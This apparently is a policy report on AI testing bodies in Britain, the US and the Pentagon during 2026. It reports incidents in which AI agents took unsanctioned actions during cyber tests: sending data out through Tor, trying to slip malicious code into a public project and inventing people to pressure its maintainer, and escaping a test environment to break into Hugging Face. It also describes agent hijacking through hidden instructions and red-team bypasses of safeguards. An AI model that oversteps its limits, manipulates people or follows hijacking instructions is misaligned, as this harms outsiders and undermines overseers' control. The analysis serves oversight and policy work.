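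The 2026 advert describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with one handling policy, national security and operations and the other handling the science. Cyber Command and the NSA share a single leader, but AISI divides the job between two people so that neither has to be both an accomplished scientist and an experienced official. If they disagree about whether to publish a sensitive result, however, someone above them may have to decide.

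### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly, because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, so it had probably started testing beforehand.

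One of the two kinds of test AISI used was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful because, even among models that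 never finish, one that always fails at step 30 is much more dangerous than one that always fails at step 3.

The result suggests that a company with weak security and nobody watching its network was in more danger than before. It does not show that Mythos Preview could defeat a well-protected company, because the range had no defenders.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain the increase from three to six. But the new version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that range before. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of its earlier estimates of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing.

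AISI then needed a harder test. Its new range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network that has been through a security review. Its designers planted no way in, so a model has to find a weakness they missed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error had given the model a head start, and again nobody was defending the network. Even so, AISI may already need a harder range, because one that a model beats every time can't measure further improvement.

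### The July incident

AISI's testing put people outside the institute at risk in July 2026. Its staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. Staff had given the models internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. On 28 July a security alert showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour.

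The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. This implies Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

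AISI was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the tests as they ran. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. But the faulty prompts are only a partial explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

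AISI has since restricted internet access and begun introducing live monitoring. It also planned an outside review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, it had another model simulate the entire outside world so that Astra could not reach anyone real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Simulation is much safer, but a model might behave differently if it notices that the people it is deceiving are simulated.

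### Access by permission

AISI has no power to demand access to a model or block its release, and it doesn't learn how companies train their leading models. But it can find problems early enough for developers to fix them. In spring 2026, for example, its red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and extract hacking advice. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, but a company could ignore the findings and release the model anyway.

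A company can also refuse to hand over a model. In early September 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. According to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI had reported on Mythos 5's misbehaviour weeks earlier, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and did not connect it to that report.

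Politico gave a better explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the request was made "because they’re American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already said it was working with the US government to widen access.

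The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, its newest model, since at least 9 September, so AISI's access to it was in doubt for at least a month. Models improved so fast between April and December 2026 that a month was a long time for Britain to prepare its defences without its own test results.

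In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude that AISI can no longer count on early access and should become useful in other ways. They want it to help British firms that test AI, partly by developing Inspect, the free testing software AISI created, which other governments' institutes already use. It could also set standards for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. This would give AISI work that no foreign government could interrupt, though they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

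AISI also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has measured how far the best of these lag behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. It can use that gap to estimate when criminals will have abilities that only a few companies control today, but it needs access to the closed models to keep the measurement up to date.

### Mission, turnover and ties to the companies

When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics who wanted a broad safety body had reason to object, since an AI system that treats job applicants unfairly can do harm without threatening national security. The government answered that AISI should concentrate on the most serious risks. The institute has kept more of its old work than its new name suggests. In 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions,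 and it has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

Staff turnover is a more immediate problem. The first of the 24-month appointments on the commission's list should end in about spring 2027, and the appointees will be even more attractive to AI companies after two years of testing their models. DSIT has defended such appointments as a way to get skills that the civil service lacks (DSIT's *Response*, 2024). Some staff see the job as a "tour of duty", and those who return to industry may take AISI's methods with them. The arrangement works as long as AISI can keep recruiting and enough people stay who remember why earlier tests went wrong.

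Henry de Zoete had taken over as AISI's director by September 2026. In November, de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as joint directors. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI asks its director to stay for at least three years, but the commitment isn't binding.

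AISI's closeness to AI companies is harder to assess. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI, other senior staff came from the same few laboratories, and AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Staff who expect to return to those employers might hesitate to embarrass them. Hogarth gave up a large sum of money to avoid a conflict of interest, but AISI could not realistically ask every engineer to promise never to work for an AI company again, because few would apply.

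The July report is evidence of some independence, since AISI named both companies' models and described what they had done. AISI also admitted its own mistakes. But it shares much of its research only with certain companies and parts of government, so outsiders can't check whether it is as frank about unpublished findings.

### A place in law

Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November 2026 that only legislation could make access compulsory. A month earlier, the government had announced a package of measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The package included planned changes to legislation and a new way of responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

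A law could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain. That would cover most frontier models, but it might not have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not put on general sale anywhere. The law also would not settle what an American company should do if the US government told it to withhold a model that British law required it to hand over. The company might delay the British release.

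Parliament could more easily protect AISI from British politics. A statute could set out the institute's duties and require it to publish its findings unless there were a security reason not to. Ministers who wanted to close it or change its purpose would then have to persuade Parliament.

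## The American civilian centre for testing AI models

The United States announced an AI testing body on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets. That would pay for about 28 technical employees at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, if the centre spent money on nothing else. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff.

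Under all three names the centre has belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST develops ways to measure things and publishes standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. This suits people who design tests, because companies can show NIST their products without worrying that it will fine them. But the centre's director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, so the centre is organisationally far from the officials who decide whether a model threatens national security.

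### Early agreements and published tests

In August 2024 the centre signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That November it set up the TRAINS Taskforce to work with other agencies on testing AI models for national security risks. The first members came from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

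The centre published some of its early results. In December 2024 it and its British counterpart reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. A month before, the two had tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American centre had got past its safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods.

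Its work on agent hijacking was probably more useful to other testers. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. In January 2025 the centre reported that the strongest attack in an existing test had succeeded 11 per cent of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its staff then had experts write new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time. A company that relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk of hijacking.

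Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. That September the centre compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

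Lutnick presented these results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, promotes American industry and so had an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Outsiders could check whether the comparison was fair because the centre published its methods and scores, but they can't check the tests it doesn't publish.

### Two directors in four months

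In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Сизов (2026) identifies him as Collin Burns in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian article that draws on the *Washington Post*. Unnamed sources told the *Post* that officials had pushed Burns out because he used to work at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

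A director who has worked for a company has a conflict of interest when testing its models. But a ban on former employees of the leading developers would exclude many of the people best able to do the job. Britain's institute hired several of its leaders from those companies.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation, and left the centre with no permanent head (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Cyber Command shares its leader with the NSA, and that leader can lend it the NSA's people and tools. But Raman already had authority over the centre as head of NIST, so his second job brings the centre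 nothing new and gives it only part of his time.

The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Congress began asking why in August, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre in November. The government had decided in June to classify its new cyber tests, which could explain some of the silence. Secrecy would be a weaker reason for withholding a report like the one on agent hijacking, which helps companies defend themselves. With no permanent director and so few staff, the centre may also have had nobody free to prepare reports for publication.

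### An order that gives the NSA the main role

Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, does not mention the centre. It makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for writing classified tests of AI's cyber abilities and designing a voluntary framework for developers. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director, and several White House officials.

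Even this role was a late addition. A May draft of the order left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days, which is long enough to run existing tests but could be too short to design a new one for an unexpected ability.

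Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and others. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, perhaps a bank and an electricity company, which can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have anything similar. Under the order, the developer may decline to take part at any stage.

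The NSA is a sensible choice for judging models' cyber abilities because it has some of the government's best hackers and knows which attacks would work against real targets. But Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists objects that its director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She wants federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from the developers, to check the assessments. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take more time and money.

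The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable to it as well as dangerous. If testing showed that a model could break into a widely used system, the agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. An assessor with no spying mission would not have that incentive. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has done this.

The order creates a testing process only for cyber abilities, so testing for biological and chemical dangers still falls largely to the centre and the agencies that help it.

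### The framework that nobody published

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August 2026, days after disclosures by two AI companies. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), Anthropic had admitted that some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during cyber tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The White House did not immediately say how it would report the test results.

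*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. The tests and the thresholds for coverage are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House had not published it when CBS News (2026) asked about it in September, and still had not by mid-October.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might help an attacker. These reasons don't apply to the rules of the process. A small developer has no seat at the White House meetings, and it needs to know whether its next model might be covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers would know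 when to expect a review while the detailed tests stayed classified.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters because the White House requested in September that new models be kept from Britain's institute. The administration later withdrew the request, but outsiders cannot tell without the framework's text whether it would allow another.

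### Is the system really voluntary?

Conner is a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues that the government now decides which models companies may release. The June order expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement, so his case rests on what officials did afterwards.

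On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. In July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called "the green light" for a general release.

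A company that has just seen a rival lose its products for more than two weeks will find a government request hard to refuse. To that extent, Conner is right that the system is less voluntary than the order suggests. But both episodes took place before the framework existed, when Mythos had alarmed officials who had no settled way of dealing with it. They could have been emergency measures that the framework was meant to replace. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries more that a president could use secret rules to favour friends, for example by giving one party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election.

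He wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. A company could then challenge the evidence against its model, so the government would need testers who could defend that evidence before a judge.

The centre seems to have had a marginal role in these events. The export controls came from its parent department, but Сизов's article describes the centre as outside the main dispute over Anthropic's models. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate repairs to software flaws, and CNBC noted that the centre was not on the list of participating agencies. The centre had by then done more than 40 evaluations, so it had relevant experience.

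### A chemistry test from a contractor

The centre has so little money that it needs other organisations to build some of its tests. DualChem, the chemistry test that the company Scale published in October 2026, came out of a research agreement announced in February 2025. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject.

DualChem's 600 questions are ambiguous, because the same chemical process may produce a medicine or a poison, whereas many earlier tests asked models for plainly harmful things. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 per cent correctly.

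The models were worse at judging which questions to refuse than at chemistry. A careful model should refuse more often when a question carries high risk and offers little benefit, but Scale's researchers found no such pattern. Even when a model identified that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered.

This suggests a weakness in the safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the models would help a criminal. To measure that, researchers would have to compare novices who used a model with novices who had only a search engine and textbooks. Someone who has a correct written answer may still fail in the laboratory. A model that is right half the time could even hinder a beginner who can't tell which answers are correct.

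Scale keeps the questions secret, so models cannot have learned the answers in training. It has offered to build similar tests in any field the government cares about. That would be quicker than waiting for the centre to hire chemists and biologists. But Scale sells testing services, and Meta, which makes AI models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. The centre needs enough expertise of its own to judge whether a contractor's test is good, just as Cyber Command needs engineers who can judge what the armed services buy for it.

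In July, NIST announced its own testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### Auditors that the companies hire

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leading AI companies agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference that day for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". More than a month later, the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their commitments.

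Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, who could examine things the centre rarely sees, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures between releases. But an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason not to upset it. Financial auditors have the same problem, which is one reason the United States has a public board that inspects their work. The centre could do something similar for AI by setting out what an audit should include and repeating a sample of the tests. That would take fewer people than testing every model itself, though probably more than it has now.

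### A force with four members

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Although its name resembles the Space Force's, it is a four-member task force, not a military service. It has no laboratory and doesn't recruit or train anyone. Trump described its job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

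"Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI of every kind. He had officially adopted it five days earlier in an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the centre's latest name uses it too. Its use does not mean that the government has found a machine more intelligent than people.

The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", with a similar coordinating role. A coordinator can prevent agencies from making duplicate requests to a developer for the same model, but he still depends on other organisations' engineers to find out what the model can do.

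### Towards the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier, in about April, to help manage the centre. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

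Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Testing is most valuable when its conclusions are inconvenient, for example when it finds that a model the president wants to celebrate is unsafe. An official who works near the president's advisers may find it harder to report such a conclusion.

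The opposite view is that the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Events in June support this view. The government restricted one company's models and delayed another's, apparently with little involvement from its civilian testers. Supporters of Britain's institute count its direct line to the prime minister's office among its strengths.

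The centre had little independence to lose. Before anyone reported the planned move, Commerce had renamed it and changed its mission by announcement, and it had lost two directors and stopped publishing. But if Kratsios and Cairncross did begin helping to run it in April, White House influence may have contributed to some of those problems.

The informality is a drawback on either view. Britain's National Cyber Force also answers to two superiors, but the government has said publicly who they are and which ministers are accountable. If Lutnick wanted CAISSI to publish a report and Kratsios did not, there would be no public rule on whom its staff should obey, and Congress would not know whom to question.

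Losing three senior people would also hurt such a small organisation. If the centre has about 28 employees, as its budget implies, they would be about a tenth of its staff. Their advice might have more influence in the White House, but they would have less time to supervise tests. Moving them would not increase the $10 million either, because Congress sets the centre's funding.

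## Testing AI inside the Pentagon

A civilian test can show that a model recognises vehicles in satellite photographs. An officer who wants to use the model to help choose targets also needs to know how often it confuses a bus with a missile launcher, in bad weather and on the military's own network. Assurance is evidence from testing and review that a system is fit for a stated use, and the Pentagon has to produce most of it itself for uses like this one.

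The two Pentagon offices that matter most for testing AI are the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The CDAO writes guidance on AI and spreads its use through the department, while the test office checks whether weapons work before troops depend on them. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. Both offices were short of staff for testing.

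### From the Joint AI Center to the Super Intelligence Office

CDAO grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon founded in June 2018 under its chief information officer. The centre coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and ran its own in fields such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment would need repair. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a successor that would also handle data. CDAO replaced the centre in 2022, and its head reported directly to her.

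In August 2025 the next deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Feinberg wrote that it would bring research and deployment closer together. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint AI Center, thought the move signaled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority".

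Shanahan seems to have been wrong about AI as a whole, since the Pentagon adopted an "AI first" strategy five months later, but he may have been right about the office's standing. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence", and Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense.

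On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, in line with the president's preferred term for AI. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes were to continue without interruption. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that the office's new website names only two of its leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the software that commanders use to combine intelligence and direct operations. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's programme director had left the job and that several other senior posts were empty. Unclear leadership matters for testing because testers who find a fault in Maven need someone with the authority to fix it.

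### Seven empty posts

CDAO's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist. Only three were filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of GAO's audit, officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others while CDAO was still restructuring after its move.

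The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors that during those months they had run into problems the council could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

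Under the plan, the services and agencies do most of the testing and CDAO provides guidance and tools, so three people are not expected to test all 378 systems themselves. Nine of the ten organisations that GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies or started to, though the ten were not a representative sample. The organisations still need central support. The Marine Corps reported that the responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models.

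The Pentagon also can't say how many testers it lacks. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, which it had not done by May 2026.

### Cuts at the weapons test office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren's office (2026) traced the decision to rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed its tests. The services had an interest in seeing their new weapons succeed, so Congress wanted a tester who did not work for them. The office's director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

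On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* puts the cut at 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The unit-by-unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) start from a lower number:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
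| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The larger figure may include units that the table leaves out. Either way, by January 2026 the office had lost between half and two-thirds of its civilian posts, while the number of programmes it oversaw had fallen by only about a third, from 265 to 173. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

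Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. Cutting 96 civilian posts could account for only a small part of that, so most would have to come from elsewhere, such as the contractors who did much of the office's analysis. Losing contractor support also cut staff off from a central store of test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults, although it did not identify a case of this.

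For AI, the office's limited reach may matter as much as its size. It oversees weapons programmes, so a target-recognition system in a drone could fall within its remit more easily than a chatbot that staff officers use for planning. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. AI developers have good reason to prefer that route because their technology changes quickly. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

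In response, Congress used the defence act for 2026 to require the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. It also wanted a report on the effects of the cuts, but the office had not delivered one by May 2026. By the end of July, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

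### What section 1533 requires

The same act gave the Pentagon its first department-wide timetable for assessing AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text, which has five main steps:

- **By 1 June 2026**, the Secretary of Defense sets up a team drawn from across the department, led by the head of CDAO.
- **By 1 January 2027**, the Secretary chooses organisations to lead on particular uses of AI. CDAO leads on business systems.
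- **By 1 June 2027**, the team finishes a standard framework for assessing models, covering performance, documentation, testing, security and ethics.
- **By 1 January 2028**, the Pentagon finishes assessing all its major AI systems with that framework.
- **On 31 December 2030**, the team closes. The Secretary must name a successor by that June, and report on its work each year for three years.

A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and support military operations or the department's other work. It must also be part of an important information system, or significantly affect one. The Pentagon would probably have to assess an AI model that 2,000 logistics officers use to plan supply flights. A much more capable model that 40 specialists use to plan cyberattacks would fall below the 500-user threshold. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that the definition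 could therefore miss some of the most powerful systems. Systems still in research are also exempt.

The act leaves the standards to the Pentagon. That is sensible where a number in law would soon be out of date, but it also means that Congress could receive a framework on time that requires very little. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that an earlier White House framework listed forbidden and high-risk uses of AI, whereas section 1533 does not call for such a list. One useful provision requires the team to work out how the Pentagon can rely on other agencies' assessments, which could save it from repeating tests that the civilian centre has already done.

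It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the team by the June 2026 deadline. It had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of doing so, but did not have to tell the public. The later deadlines have not yet arrived.

The timetable for the assessment framework is slow compared with the one for buying AI. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its purchasing rules so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Those changes were due in early October, about eight months before the framework.

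Autonomous weapons go through a separate review. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops use it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, and the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of any waiver.

### Planning for more advanced AI

Another section of the act created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must prepare the Pentagon for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems as capable as people at almost any mental task. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, its work includes examining how people could override such systems.

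The committee was due to be in place by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June that it was, though the Pentagon was not required to announce it. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year. It has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. Its members already have demanding jobs, so they may leave the report to junior officials who can't settle disagreements between the services.

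The act also ordered a task force on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where people can try out AI without affecting live systems. CDAO had to set up the task force by April 2026 and brief Congress by August. Sandboxes are mainly for training and experiments, and Congress wanted them to suit beginners as well as experts. They could also help testers find faults safely. But a model that behaves well in a sandbox may still fail with real data, and the act does not specify how the Pentagon should decide that a system is ready to leave the sandbox.

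The Congressional Research Service says the act's limit on cutting cyber red teams covers certain teams that support operational testing. The test office's cyber unit had recovered from five posts to nine by January 2026. The new law probably had little to do with that, because the whole office had already reached 45 posts by September 2025.

### $138 million for using AI

Cyber Command requested $5 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The command wants software that can sort through large amounts of data and respond to threats faster than people can.

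A comparable figure for testing is hard to find. Section 1533 provides no money for its team. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the operational test office $10.6 million to oversee more fast-track weapons of every kind, and the civilian testing centre receives $10 million a year for all its work. Cyber Command is only one of the Pentagon's many AI buyers, but its request is more than six times those two sums combined.

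Some of the $138 million will presumably pay for testing. In spring 2026 Reid Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, told Axios (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*) that staff "prove it out" before relying on a model, for example by checking that it avoids hospitals. He ruled out AI tools that act with no human involved. But his colleagues were running AI projects across the command, and one official told Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". If each team also tests in its own way, the command will struggle to compare results.

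Novotny was building systems that would let operators switch between models from different companies and even different countries. He said they might want an open Chinese model, which would require a waiver because the 2026 act bans Chinese AI from the Pentagon.

### When the supplier sets conditions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why being able to switch AI providers is useful but not enough. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company let the military use its Claude models but prohibited using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

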